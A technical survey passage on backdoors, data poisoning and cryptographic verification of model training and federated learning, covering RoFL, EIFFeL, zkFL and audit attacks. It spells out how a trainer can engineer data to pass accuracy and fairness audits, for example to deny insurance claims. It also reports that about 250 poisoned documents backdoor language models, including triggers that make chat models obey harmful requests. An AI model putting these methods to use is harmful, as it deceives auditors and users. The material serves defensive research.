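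With a flag-like pattern spread across the picture as the trigger, the backdoor worked 91 per cent of the time on average when the attacker could see the model. Without that access, the average was between 49 and 68 per cent, depending on the batch size. Ordinary poisoned pictures worked over 99 per cent of the time. A less suitable trigger, nine white lines, worked at most 34 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Both triggers changed 30 per cent of the picture, so they were far more conspicuous than a single bright pixel. The tests used small image models, and success varied widely between target labels.

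If the trainer may choose the randomness r, a proof of training does not rule out reordering attacks, because an honest shuffle could have produced any order. The backdoor attack may repeat some pictures and leave out others, so a verifier can stop it by requiring the program to use each example exactly once per epoch. But if the program draws its batches independently at random, an honest run could also produce a sequence with those repeats and omissions.

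Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness used to select batches came from. One way is for the verifier to send a random seed, from which Train derives the order of the records. If the trainer could pick its own seed, it could train with many different ones and keep the model it liked best. The trainer should also commit to its numbered dataset before it receives the seed, because otherwise it could number the records so that the shuffle put them in the order it wanted.

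### Passing an audit with engineered data

Even if the data and the seed are fixed, the trainer can design the dataset before committing to it. Luck and colleagues show that also requiring a proof that the model is accurate on a test set fails to catch a bad dataset if the trainer knows the test set in advance.

In one example, an insurance company uses a private model to approve or deny claims, and the company saves money when claims are denied. An auditor gives the company a set of claims with the correct decisions. The company proves in zero knowledge that its model was trained honestly on a committed dataset and that it decides at least 95 per cent of the auditor's claims correctly.

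To cheat, the company designs its training data as follows:

1. It includes every claim in the audit set, with the correct decision.
2. For each of these claims and each numerical feature, it adds two copies, one with the feature slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered, by an amount ε.
3. It labels all the altered copies "deny".
4. It trains a decision tree in the prescribed way until every final branch contains only one kind of decision.

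Suppose the only feature is the amount claimed, ε is 1, and the audit set contains a valid claim for 500. The company adds claims for 499 and 501 with the label "deny". The tree learns to approve amounts between 499.5 and 500.5, so it passes the test on that claim but denies a valid claim for 510. With 1,000 audit claims and ten features, the company would need 20,000 altered copies.

Luck and colleagues prove that such a tree approves a claim only if it lies within ε of an audit claim on every feature. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, so each final branch covers a box-shaped region. If an approving branch stretched from an audit claim to a point ε or more away on some feature, its box would also contain one of the altered copies, which is impossible because that copy is labelled "deny" and no final branch contains examples with both labels.

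They tested versions of the attack on six public datasets, including records of employment, income and credit. The audit set usually had 1,000 records, and they held back 30 per cent of each dataset to represent fresh cases. To make the model as inaccurate as possible, they gave the altered copies the opposite of the correct label and reversed the labels in the rest of the training data. In one case, the model was over 99 per cent accurate on the audit set but less than 30 per cent accurate on fresh cases. In the insurance version, tested on employment records, the share of denials looked normal in the audit but approached 100 per cent on fresh cases.

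A similar attack defeats fairness audits. The auditor compares how often the model decides in favour of men and of women. The trainer labels the audit records at random, so that both groups get favourable decisions about equally often, but labels the altered copies by sex. On three datasets, the gap between the groups was close to zero in the audit and close to the maximum on other data.

Another version needs no knowledge of the audit. A trainer can prove that it added the noise required for differential privacy, but the amount of noise is calibrated to hide one example. If the trainer puts 50 copies of a patient's record into the dataset, that patient has much more influence on the model than the calculation allows for. The proof is still valid, but the patient no longer has the promised protection.

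The evidence is strongest for single decision trees. The attack on XGBoost required more copies of the audit set, but it then succeeded on all three datasets tested. The gap was smaller for a neural network trained on employment records, which was 89 per cent accurate in the audit and 70 per cent accurate on other data. The researchers describe the neural network results as preliminary.

The auditor might also ask for a proof that the training data resemble the audit data. Luck and colleagues show that the trainer can pass many such tests by adding more copies of the audit set, which brings the averages closer together. On employment records, the engineered data matched the audit set more closely than honest data did. Their theorem covers only tests based on averages and similar summaries. A search for duplicate records might still expose the copies, although a trainer could presumably vary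 them slightly.

### How this differs from ordinary poisoning

In ordinary data poisoning, an outsider attacks the model's provider by contributing a limited share of the training data, and the provider can inspect the data and the model for signs of tampering. Luck and colleagues point out that in the audit attack, the provider is the attacker. It controls all the training data and may include no honest examples, while the auditor can see neither the data nor the model. Asking the provider to run a defence against poisoning does not help, because the provider can ignore the request.

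A customer that hires a trainer with private data of its own is in the auditor's position. A federation's server can face the same problem if it rewards clients for models that score well on a public test set.

Luck and colleagues looked at nine published schemes for certifying private models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as they stand: the scheme for differential privacy and two fairness schemes in which the provider chooses or produces the data used for the check. Three schemes for proving accuracy become vulnerable if the auditor uses a public test set, a use their designers mention. Of the three that resist the attack, one makes the provider commit to its model before the client reveals the test data, and the other two check the model's answers to real customers.

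The researchers stress that they have not broken the cryptography. Each proof establishes a true statement about a particular dataset, but an auditor wants to know how the model will behave on data it has not seen.

### Fresh audit data

The remedy is to choose the audit data independently of the model and its training data. The provider commits to its model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample, so the provider cannot tailor the model to the test. The provider then proves that the committed model does well on the sample.

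For accuracy, Luck and colleagues calculate how large the sample must be. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate, δ a margin and n the number of fresh examples. The auditor accepts if the measured error is at most t + δ. The chance of rejecting a model with a true error of t or less, or of accepting one with a true error above t + 2δ, is then in each case at most

2 · e^(−2nδ²)

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, this is 2 · e^(−8), or about 0.0007. An auditor that wants an error rate of at most 5 per cent would accept a measured rate of up to 7 per cent and could be confident that the true rate was no higher than 9 per cent. Halving the margin to 0.01 requires four times as many examples.

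An audit usually reveals the sample to the provider, so the auditor needs new data each time. The auditor could instead hide the sample with further cryptography or keep checking the model on customers' queries. Fresh data do not solve the problem with differential privacy, because it depends on the training records.

A fresh sample would not reveal most backdoors either, because it would rarely contain a trigger, and one triggered input would add only a single error to a test that tolerates several hundred. Tan and colleagues propose instead measuring how much a model's error on its training data rises under a series of small changes to its parameters. They report that this check flags backdoored models that an accuracy test misses, but their threat model does not include a provider that can forge the committed dataset.

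### How few poisoned documents are enough

A trainer can also prove that it trained honestly without knowing that its data are poisoned. Developers of language models collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would become impractical as datasets grew.

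In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of poisoning depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

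Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of that data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

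In two further experiments, the attack's success also depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on how many clean ones. In the first, the researchers resumed the training of a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the second, they fine-tuned finished chat models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise.

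Spot checks are unlikely to find so few poisoned documents. If the ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million documents. A verifier that read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. A proof of training would still correctly show that the trainer had used the whole committed dataset as agreed.

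These figures apply to a single trainer with all the data in one place, not to federated learning, where averaging dilutes each client's contribution. The gibberish backdoor is also simple, and more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned examples. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further fine-tuning. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

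## Can clients prove that their updates stay within limits without revealing them?

Proving that an update passes a public test, such as being no larger than an agreed limit, is much simpler than proving a whole training run. The client sends its update in hidden form with a zero-knowledge proof that it passes the test, and the server adds up only the updates whose proofs are valid. A size limit enforced this way stops the oversized updates used in model replacement, even when secure aggregation hides every individual update from the server, but the proof does not show that the client trained on anything.

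### How much a limit restrains an attacker

Most schemes limit the update's length, or L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. An update of (3, 4) has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. A simpler limit applies to the largest absolute value, the L∞ norm, which is 4 here.

Suppose n clients take part in a round, k of them are malicious, and nobody can submit an update longer than B. With η = 1, the malicious clients together move the shared model by the sum of their updates divided by n. The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so

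‖(1/n) Σ u_i‖ ≤ (1/n) Σ ‖u_i‖ ≤ kB/n

where both sums run over the k malicious clients. They reach kB/n only if they all submit updates of the maximum length in the same direction.

In the model-replacement example, ten clients took part, the shared model was at G = 1.0 and the backdoor worked at 1.2. The attacker's scaled update of 2.0 moved the model by 0.2 in one round. With a limit of B = 0.5, the attacker can move it by only 0.05 per round. But if the honest clients' updates stay near zero and the attacker takes part in every round, the model reaches 1.2 after four rounds and the backdoor works.

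Honest clients' updates can slow or stop the attack if they push the model the other way. If each of the nine honest clients sent −0.05, the ten updates would add up to 0.05, so the model would rise by 0.005 per round and the attacker would need 40 rounds. If each sent −0.06, the model would move away from 1.2. A limit on update size therefore works best against backdoors that the honest clients' data contradict.

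### RoFL step by step

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that adds such proofs to secure aggregation with a single server. A round works as follows:

1. Each client trains as usual, shortens its update if it exceeds the limit, and rounds every value to a small whole number of, for example, 8 or 16 bits.
2. It commits to each value w separately. The commitment is a pair of numbers, g^w · h^r and g^r, where g and h are public and r is the client's secret mask for that value.
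3. It proves in zero knowledge that each w lies in the permitted range.
4. If the limit applies to the update's length, the client also commits to the square of each value. It proves that these are the correct squares and that their sum is below B².
5. The server checks the proofs and discards any update whose proof fails.
6. It multiplies the commitments to the remaining updates, which gives a commitment to their sum.
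7. The clients help the server recover the total of their masks without revealing the individual ones. The server checks this total and then removes it to obtain the sum of the updates.

A client can prove the range in step 3 by writing the value in binary. For example, 5 is 101, or 4 + 0 + 1. The client commits to each binary digit b, proves that it is 0 or 1 by showing that b · (b − 1) = 0, and proves that the digits represent the committed value. With three digits, this proves that the value is between 0 and 7. Negative values need an offset. RoFL uses a proof system called Bulletproofs, which combines the range proofs for all the parameters into one short proof.

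The range proof is necessary even when the limit applies only to the total length, because the numbers wrap around. In the toy commitment scheme described earlier, exponents wrap around at 11. Without a range proof, a client could submit the value 10, whose square, 100, wraps around to 1. The sum of squares would look small although the value was far too large.

The same toy scheme, with g = 2 and h = 3, illustrates the last two steps. In the earlier example, the updates 2 and 1, with the masks 5 and 3, had a combined commitment of 2. In RoFL, the clients also publish the remainders of 2^5 and 2^3 after division by 23, which are 9 and 8. Once the server has recovered the total mask, 8, it checks that 2^8 and 9 · 8 have the same remainder, which is 3. It then divides the combined commitment by the remainder of 3^8, which is 6. The result is 8, because 8 · 6 = 48 has remainder 2. Since 8 is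 2^3, the updates add up to 3.

Finding an exponent this way is infeasible when the exponent is very large, but the sum of the updates is small enough for the server to find it quickly.

Without the check on the total mask, a client could pass the range proof and then change the sum by lying about its mask. If the check fails, the server abandons the round and starts again with other clients. The system relies on the server to run these checks honestly, but the updates stay private even if the server cheats.

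### Setting the limit and paying for the proofs

A fixed limit becomes too loose as the model converges, because honest updates usually shrink. Lycklama and colleagues therefore have clients report the lengths of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. A minority of lying clients cannot push the median beyond the range of the honest reports, so the server does not need proof that each report is true. A much tighter limit would slow training, because honest clients would have to shorten their updates too.

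Range proofs account for most of the computation. For an update with 262,000 parameters, a client with 16 virtual processors took 157 seconds to prove the update's length, and a weaker machine with two virtual processors took 514 seconds. The server took about 20 seconds to check each client's proof. Each client sent 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of the plain update.

The amount of data each client sends and the time it takes to produce the proof both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. For ResNet-18, which has about 11 million, each client would have to send roughly 3 gigabytes in every round and spend nearly two hours on the proof, even on the faster machine.

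If the limit applies to each value separately, the server can reduce the proving work with spot checks. It picks random parameters after the clients have committed to their updates, so they can no longer change them. If 0.5 per cent of the values in a malicious update exceed the limit, checking about 3,700 of the 262,000 leaves one chance in 100 million of missing them all. This cut the client's proving time from 154 seconds to 9. An attacker that needed only a few large values could still escape detection. Spot checks are unsafe for a limit on an update's total length, because a single value that wraps around can defeat the limit.

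Lycklama and colleagues also timed complete rounds with 48 clients. For an image classifier with 273,000 parameters, a round took 21 seconds with ordinary secure aggregation and would have taken an estimated 2,250 seconds with full proofs of length. Spot checks on single values cut this to 131 seconds. Compressing the updates cut the time with proofs of length to 208 seconds, but the model's accuracy fell from 86 to 82 per cent. The relative slowdown was smaller for a text model that took longer to train, where spot checks lengthened rounds from 881 seconds to 1,114.

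### Richer tests and cheaper ones

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the server choose any test that it can write as a series of additions and multiplications on a single update. The clients check one another's proofs under the server's supervision.

To make such a proof possible without revealing the update, each client splits its update into shares and gives one to every other client. Suppose at most one client is malicious and the secret value is 4. The sender picks a random line that starts at 4, say 4 + 3x, and hands out its values at x = 1 to 4, which are 7, 10, 13 and 16. One share reveals nothing about the secret, but any two determine the line. If one client reports 12 instead of 10, the other three points still fall on a line, so the server can identify the false value. To protect against more malicious clients, the sender uses a curve of higher degree. Clients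 can also add up their shares of several updates, which lets the server reconstruct the sum without learning the individual values.

The client also sends shares of a proof. The proof encodes the inputs and outputs of all the multiplications in the test as three polynomials, f, g and h, for which f · g = h if the calculation is correct. The other clients and the server check this equation at one random point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false calculation will almost certainly fail the check.

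EIFFeL tolerates malicious clients as long as they make up less than a third of the total. It removes invalid updates and continues, so an attacker cannot halt training by submitting them. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as without an attack, and each round took 2.4 seconds. Computing time grows with the square of the number of clients, so larger federations are much slower.

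A server could use EIFFeL to compare the direction of each update with that of an update it computed from clean data, as in FLTrust. But EIFFeL checks each update separately, so the server cannot use it to take a median or apply Krum. And because the test is public, a malicious client can run it on its own update and adjust the update until it passes.

*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation needed for the length test by making the test approximate. In its system, RiseFL, the client commits to its update and then proves facts about the update's products with a set of random vectors, instead of about every value in the update.

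An example with vectors of 1s and −1s shows why this works. The dot products of the update (3, 4) with (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 7 and −1. Their squares, 49 and 1, average 25, which is the squared length of the update. The same is true of any update when the average covers all such vectors, so a random sample of them gives an estimate of the length. An update slightly over the limit may pass, but the chance of this falls towards zero as the update gets longer.

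Zhu and colleagues, who designed RiseFL, report from their own comparisons that it reduced clients' computing time by a factor of up to 53 compared with RoFL and up to 164 compared with EIFFeL. They also report that it was up to 28 times faster than ACORN, another system that combines secure aggregation with zero-knowledge proofs about the hidden updates.

| | RoFL | EIFFeL | RiseFL |
|---|---|---|---|
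| Test | Largest value or length | Any calculation on a single update | Approximate length |
| Malicious clients allowed | No fixed share for checking proofs; under half if the median sets the limit | Under a third | Under half |
| Cost | 157 seconds of proving for 262,000 parameters | 161 seconds of proving and checking for 10,000 parameters, as measured by Zhu and colleagues | Up to 53 times less client computing than RoFL |
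| Reported effect | Stops replacement in a single round | No loss of accuracy with 10% malicious clients | Detects various attacks |

The zPROBE system (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022) derives its limits from the clients' updates. The server randomly groups clients and calculates a median from the groups' combined updates. Each client must then prove that its update is close enough to that median. This brings some of the benefit of a median to secure aggregation without the server having to sort individual updates.

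### Which backdoors fit inside the limit

Lycklama and colleagues tested limits on the length of updates against backdoors on common and rare inputs. In one task, 3,383 clients trained a model to recognise digits, with 30 per round. In the other, 100 clients trained on CIFAR-10, with 40 per round. They classed sevens and green cars as common inputs, and the attacker wanted the model to read the sevens as ones and label the cars as birds. The rare inputs were European-style sevens and Southwest Airlines planes.

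A suitable limit stopped attacks that relied on one scaled update, whether they targeted common or rare inputs. The attackers knew the limit and adapted their updates to it, in one version using the Neurotoxin method.

When the attacker instead had one client in every round, the success rate on common inputs stayed below 10 per cent throughout training. On rare inputs, it reached 50 per cent after 75 rounds for digits and after 500 rounds for CIFAR-10. Stamping a pattern of pixels on the common pictures made them behave like rare ones, and raised the success rate by more than 85 percentage points for digits and 25 for CIFAR-10.

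An attacker with enough clients could succeed even on common inputs without a trigger. The success rate passed 50 per cent when 8 of the 30 clients in each round were malicious for the digits task, and 20 of the 40 for CIFAR-10. With that many malicious clients, crafting the updates brought little extra benefit, since clients that only relabelled their data and then trained as prescribed did at least 60 per cent as well.

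These findings help explain why Fenaux and colleagues could plant a backdoor with a single malicious client despite a limit on update size. Their backdoor used a trigger, and their malicious client was one of 20, a larger share than one in 30 or 40.

Lycklama and colleagues reply that a limit still stops the easiest attacks. An attacker with a single phone has a fair chance of being selected at some point, and without a limit, being selected once is enough. They estimate that an attacker would need more than 1 per cent of the clients to take part in round after round, or hundreds of thousands of devices in a large federation. In their digits task, an attacker would have to control about 113 of the 3,383 clients to have one selected in an average round.

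This reply is convincing for phones but not for a federation of ten hospitals. One malicious hospital could supply a tenth of the updates in every round, which is three times the attacker's share in the digits test.

Lycklama and colleagues also argue that backdoors on rare inputs exploit a model's ability to learn from a few examples that most clients do not have. A useful model needs this ability, for example to read European sevens correctly. A limit tight enough to keep out the backdoor would also prevent this kind of learning. They suggest that differential privacy could reduce the memorisation of rare examples, but would make the model somewhat less accurate and less fair.

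### Proving that a model is good

Newer designs have clients prove something about the quality of their models. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the server trains a benchmark model on a small clean dataset and sends it to the clients. Each client trains its own model and calculates that model's cosine similarity to the benchmark. It then sends the server a hash of its model and a proof that it calculated the similarity correctly. Only the highest-ranking clients upload their models.

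This saves bandwidth but gives less privacy than a proof about a hidden update, because the server receives the selected models. The scheme also assumes that clients trained honestly, which would require a separate proof. Without that proof, a malicious client that has the benchmark could tune its model to score well on it.

Taherpour and Wang (2026), in *ZK-HybridFL*, do without a central server. Participants publish their models on a shared ledger, a record that everyone can read and extend:

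1. A participant trains a model and commits to it and to a private batch of test examples.
2. It publishes the model, its loss on the test batch and a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the loss correctly.
3. Before adding this entry to the ledger, it picks several recent entries at random and checks their proofs.
4. It links its own entry to the valid ones with the lowest losses.

An entry is confirmed once enough later entries build on it, and participants combine the confirmed models into the next shared model. Few later entries build on those with high losses, so these drop out. Participants keep training while their proofs are being prepared, and they have two rounds to deliver them. Taherpour and Wang report that ZK-HybridFL learned faster and reached higher accuracy than two earlier ledger-based systems, and that it still performed well when a substantial share of participants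 were malicious or idle.

The proof keeps the test examples private, but everyone can see the model. Participants choose their own test examples and commit to them after training, so a dishonest participant could presumably choose examples that its model handles well. A test on honestly chosen examples would still miss most backdoors.

### Limits on fine-tuning

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, apply the same idea to a hired party that adapts an existing model. A provider publishes a commitment to a base model W₀. The hired party fine-tunes it and commits to the result, W*. A verifier, such as a regulator, wants to know that the change Δ = W* − W₀ stayed within a stated policy, without seeing the parameters. The paper describes proofs for three policies:

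- **Norm:** the length of Δ is at most ε. The prover multiplies Δ by random vectors of 1s and −1s and proves that every product is below a threshold.
- **Rank:** Δ is a sum of at most r matrices, each of which is the product of one column and one row of numbers. The prover encodes the matrices as polynomials, and the verifier compares the two sides at one random point.
- **Sparsity:** at most k parameters have changed. The prover commits to a hidden list of changes and proves that random weighted sums of Δ match those of the list.

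The rank policy suits LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. A 768 × 768 matrix in GPT-2 contains 589,824 numbers, but describing a rank-8 change to it takes only 8 · (768 + 768) = 12,288. Short proofs depend on this kind of structure. Shang and colleagues show that a proof for arbitrary changes must grow in proportion to the number of parameters, at least if its security does not rest on computational hardness.

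They tested the system on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 8. Creating the proof took 6.2 minutes on one processor core, and checking it took about a hundredth of a second. The proof was 1.7 megabytes long, compared with 216 megabytes for the full list of parameter changes. But the prototype only simulated some of the cryptography, so these times are only approximate.

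The norm test's reported accuracy is hard to reconcile with its design. Shang and colleagues report that it rejected 498 of 500 changes that were 1.5 times the permitted length. They used 40 random vectors, and their formula puts the threshold at about 4.4ε. If the products follow a bell curve, as they should for a change spread over many parameters, the test would reject only about 13 per cent of such changes. It would reject 99 per cent only if they were about 2.7 times the permitted length.

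Even a perfect test would not rule out backdoors. A hired party can train a rank-8 LoRA update on poisoned examples and truthfully prove that the update has rank 8. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs limit how the parameters change, not how the model behaves, and they recommend testing its behaviour separately. Limiting an update's length does put some limit on behaviour. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the parameters, an update of length ε can change the output by at most Lε. But L may be so large that the model could still read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign within this bound.

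## Can the server prove that it combined the updates correctly?

Clients' proofs about their own updates do not protect them from a dishonest server, and in ordinary federated learning clients cannot check whether the server added the updates correctly. Guo, Liu and colleagues warn in *VeriFL* that an attacker who takes over the server could forge the result to violate clients' privacy or launch other attacks.

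### Three ways to falsify a sum

Korneev and Ramon point out that a server can omit, replace or insert updates. Suppose the shared model is at 10 and three hospitals send the updates 2, 1 and 3. Their average is 2, so combining them correctly moves the model to 12. If the server omits the third update, the average is 1.5 and the model moves to 11.5. If it replaces the 3 with −9, the average is −2 and the model moves to 8. If it inserts a fourth update of −10, the average is −1 and the model moves to 9.

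A server can also cheat before it adds the updates. *zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) mentions servers that simulate fake clients or favour clients that an attacker has already compromised. A correct sum doesn't protect against this, so the clients also need to know who is taking part.

### Checking the sum with hashes

The hospitals can check the total with a homomorphic hash, a short fingerprint that they can combine in the same way as homomorphic commitments. In a toy version, the hash of v is the remainder when 2^v is divided by 23. The hospitals send one another their hashes, which are 4, 2 and 8. The product of these is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. When the server reports a sum of 6, each hospital calculates 2^6 = 64, also gets 18 and accepts. The three false sums, 3, −6 and −4, would give 8, 9 and 13, which don't match.

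Real systems use much larger numbers, and they can also use a different base for each parameter and multiply the results, so that one short hash covers a whole update. But anyone can work out a small value from its bare hash by hashing each possible value until one matches. VerifyNet and VeriFL, which *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) lists among the early systems of this kind, therefore combine homomorphic hashes with random masking or commitments.

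In VerifyNet, each client sends five extra values with its update. The server adds these up too, and the clients use the totals to check the result. The extra data each client sends grows with the size of the model, whereas in VeriFL it grows only with the number of clients, which is usually far smaller.

VeriFL's clients can also check several rounds at once. Suppose the sums in two rounds are 6 and 4, and the combined hashes are 18 and 16. The clients draw random coefficients, say 3 and 2, and check that the hash of 3 · 6 + 2 · 4 = 26 equals 18³ · 16². Both sides leave a remainder of 16. Checking rounds together saves time because hashing a long list of parameters is the slow step, but clients may train on a false model for several rounds before they notice.

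These protocols are easy to get wrong. *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"* (Guo, 2022) reported a security flaw in the original VeriFL and proposed a patch that is secure if the number of malicious parties stays below a threshold.

### Proving the sum in zero knowledge

In zkFL, the server proves the sum itself. Each client commits to its update, signs the commitment and sends both to the server with the update and the random number that hides it. The server then proves three things:

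1. Each commitment contains the update and random number that the server used.
2. The reported total is the sum of those updates.
3. The client in question signed each commitment.

The clients do not have to exchange hashes or see one another's updates, but the server sees all of them.

For ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 23.5 million parameters, the server took 55 minutes to create a proof, and checking it took about half as long. Clients needed 10 to 20 minutes to commit to an update for the smaller ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues describe a second version in which the computers that maintain a blockchain check the proof. A client then only looks up the result but must wait for the record to become final, which takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin.

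A zero-knowledge proof is a lot of work to verify an addition. The server could instead reveal the total of the random numbers, and the clients could multiply the signed commitments and compare the product with a commitment to the server's claimed sum. A zero-knowledge proof becomes more useful when the server does something more complicated than adding, because it can cover any computation.

### Old updates with valid signatures

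In some systems, such as SVeriFL, clients sign their updates, and the server combines the signatures to show that every value in the sum came from a client. Korneev and Ramon warn that a server can pass this check by reusing signed updates from earlier rounds. If the third hospital once signed an update of −8, the server can use it in place of the hospital's current update of 3 and report a sum of −5.

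Clients can prevent this by signing the round number together with the update. zkFL seems to need the same precaution, because clients sign only their commitments in the published description.

### Correct sums of poisoned updates

None of these checks tests whether the updates are good. If the third hospital sends −40, its hash is computed from −40, so the check passes and the clients accept a total of −37.

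Korneev and Ramon compared 17 protocols for verifying how updates are combined. Almost all assume that clients are honest or, at worst, honest-but-curious, meaning they follow the rules but try to learn about one another's data. The exception is BytoChain, a blockchain system in which a committee checks properties of the clients' uploads. Korneev and Ramon say this partially mitigates poisoning and free-riding.

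The table shows their assessment of five systems. C is the number of clients, D is the number of parameters and E is the number of rounds that VeriFL checks together.

| System | Method | Assumed clients | Checking work per client grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyNet | Hashes and extra sums | Honest-but-curious | D |
| VeriFL | Hashes | Honest-but-curious | C + D/E |
| SVeriFL | Signatures | Honest-but-curious | D |
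| zkFL | Zero-knowledge proof | Honest | C · D |
| BytoChain | Commitments on a blockchain | Malicious | C + D |

Assuming that clients behave well is common for federations of organisations, but Korneev and Ramon advise against it. They argue that a protocol that can withstand malicious clients gives participants a reason not to cheat.

### A filter that the server can prove

A federation could deal with dishonest clients and a dishonest server together by having the server filter the updates and prove that it applied the filter correctly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter designed for this purpose, meant for federations of organisations in which at most half are malicious.

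Suppose four hospitals train a model with two parameters. Three send the honest updates (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 8), and the fourth sends (30, −40). The filter works as follows:

1. Each client divides its update by its length. This gives (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). It publishes commitments to these values and to the original length.
2. The server adds up the shortened updates to get a reference, (2.6, 1.4).
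3. It calculates each update's cosine similarity to the reference. The results are 0.91, 0.99, 0.91 and 0.15.
4. It excludes every update below a public threshold, say 0.9, and averages the others at their original lengths. The result is about (4.33, 5).

Dividing by length prevents a huge update from dominating the reference. But the last step restores the original lengths, and the published rule does not limit them. If the fourth hospital sent (300, 400), which points in the same direction as (3, 4), the update would pass the filter and shift the average to about (78, 104). Since the clients already commit to their lengths, a range proof for each length could presumably prevent this.

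### How the server proves each step

The server sees the updates in plain form. The proofs hide them only from the other clients and outside auditors, who read the commitments and proofs on a public bulletin board where nobody can delete or change an entry.

**Similarity.** Anyone can multiply the clients' commitments to get commitments to the reference. The server then commits to each update's dot product with the reference (2.68 for the first hospital) and to the squared length of the reference (8.72). It proves that it computed these numbers correctly from the committed updates. The calculation uses only multiplication and addition, which suit zero-knowledge proofs.

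**Threshold.** Cosine similarity involves a division and a square root, which are awkward to prove. Since each shortened update u has length 1, the server can avoid both by proving

(r · u)² ≥ T² · ‖r‖² and r · u ≥ 0

where r is the reference and T is the threshold. For the first hospital, 2.68² = 7.18 is more than 0.81 · 8.72 = 7.06, so its update passes. For the fourth, 0.44² is only 0.19. The second condition is necessary because squaring would make an update in the opposite direction look similar. The server commits to a 1 for each update that passes and a 0 for each that fails, and proves that the hidden digit is correct without revealing it.

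**Average.** The server multiplies each update by its hidden digit and its original length, then adds up the results. To hide how many clients it excluded, it also has to prove the division without revealing the divisor. The first parameter's total is 13 and three updates passed, so the average, rounded to a whole number, is 4. The server proves that 3 · 4 differs from 13 by no more than half of 3. A false average of 5 would fail, because 15 differs from 13 by 2. (The real system keeps fractions by multiplying all values by a large power of two before rounding.)

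The server cannot choose which updates the proof covers, because the verifier builds the statement that the server must prove. That statement includes every validly signed submission that reached the bulletin board before the deadline. Each signature also covers the training session and round, so an update from an earlier session or round does not count.

In the basic version, the server checks that the shortened updates have length 1, so a loophole remains if the server colludes with a client. In an optional extension, clients themselves prove that their updates have this length.

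### Why not prove a median?

Medians and Krum are harder to prove because they involve sorting. An ordinary sorting program chooses each step based on the data, but a proof must not reveal those choices, so it has to cover the worst case every time. Even a single comparison takes a fair amount of computation because it requires a range proof.

With 100 clients and a million parameters, the threshold filter makes two comparisons per client, or 200 in all, to decide which updates to keep. To prove a coordinate-wise median, the server would have to show where each client's value lies relative to the median for every parameter, which takes about 100 million comparisons. Krum requires computing the distances between 4,950 pairs of updates before any sorting.

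### Accuracy under attack

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter on handwritten characters, tweets and an artificial dataset, with 10 to 40 per cent of clients malicious. They used label flipping and five other attacks, in which the attacker crafted updates to reduce the model's accuracy. These five included Min-Max, Min-Sum, the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, and Mimic, in which all the malicious clients copy one unusual honest client.

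The table gives the average loss of accuracy compared with plain averaging without an attack.

| Method | Average loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| FLAegis (the group's earlier filter, impractical to prove) | 1.8 |
| Provable filter | 2.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.8 |
| Krum, given the true number of attackers | 4.1 |
| Lomar | 10.4 |
| M3D-FL | 19.5 |
| SafeFL | 21.9 |

On average, a filter simple enough to prove did about as well as a median, but some results were worse. On the artificial dataset, accuracy fell from 92 to about 80 per cent when 40 per cent of clients pushed the model in the opposite direction to their honest updates.

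The researchers did not test backdoors, and they used existing attacks rather than designing one against this filter. An attacker who knows the threshold could craft updates that fall just above it. The researchers argue that such an attacker gets less feedback if the excluded updates are kept secret.

The accuracy tests used a fixed threshold. The designers also describe using the average similarity as the threshold, so that the filter adapts as training progresses. But even when every client is honest, some will fall below the average, and the server may exclude up to half of the clients. A more elaborate version first tests whether the similarities form two groups.

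### What the proofs cost

Lesaignoux and colleagues estimated these times for a powerful cloud server. The last column shows the extra time needed to check the clients' own proofs of length.

| Parameters | Clients | Creating the proof | Checking it | Checking clients' length proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds | 168 seconds |
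| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 seconds | 84 seconds | 168 seconds |
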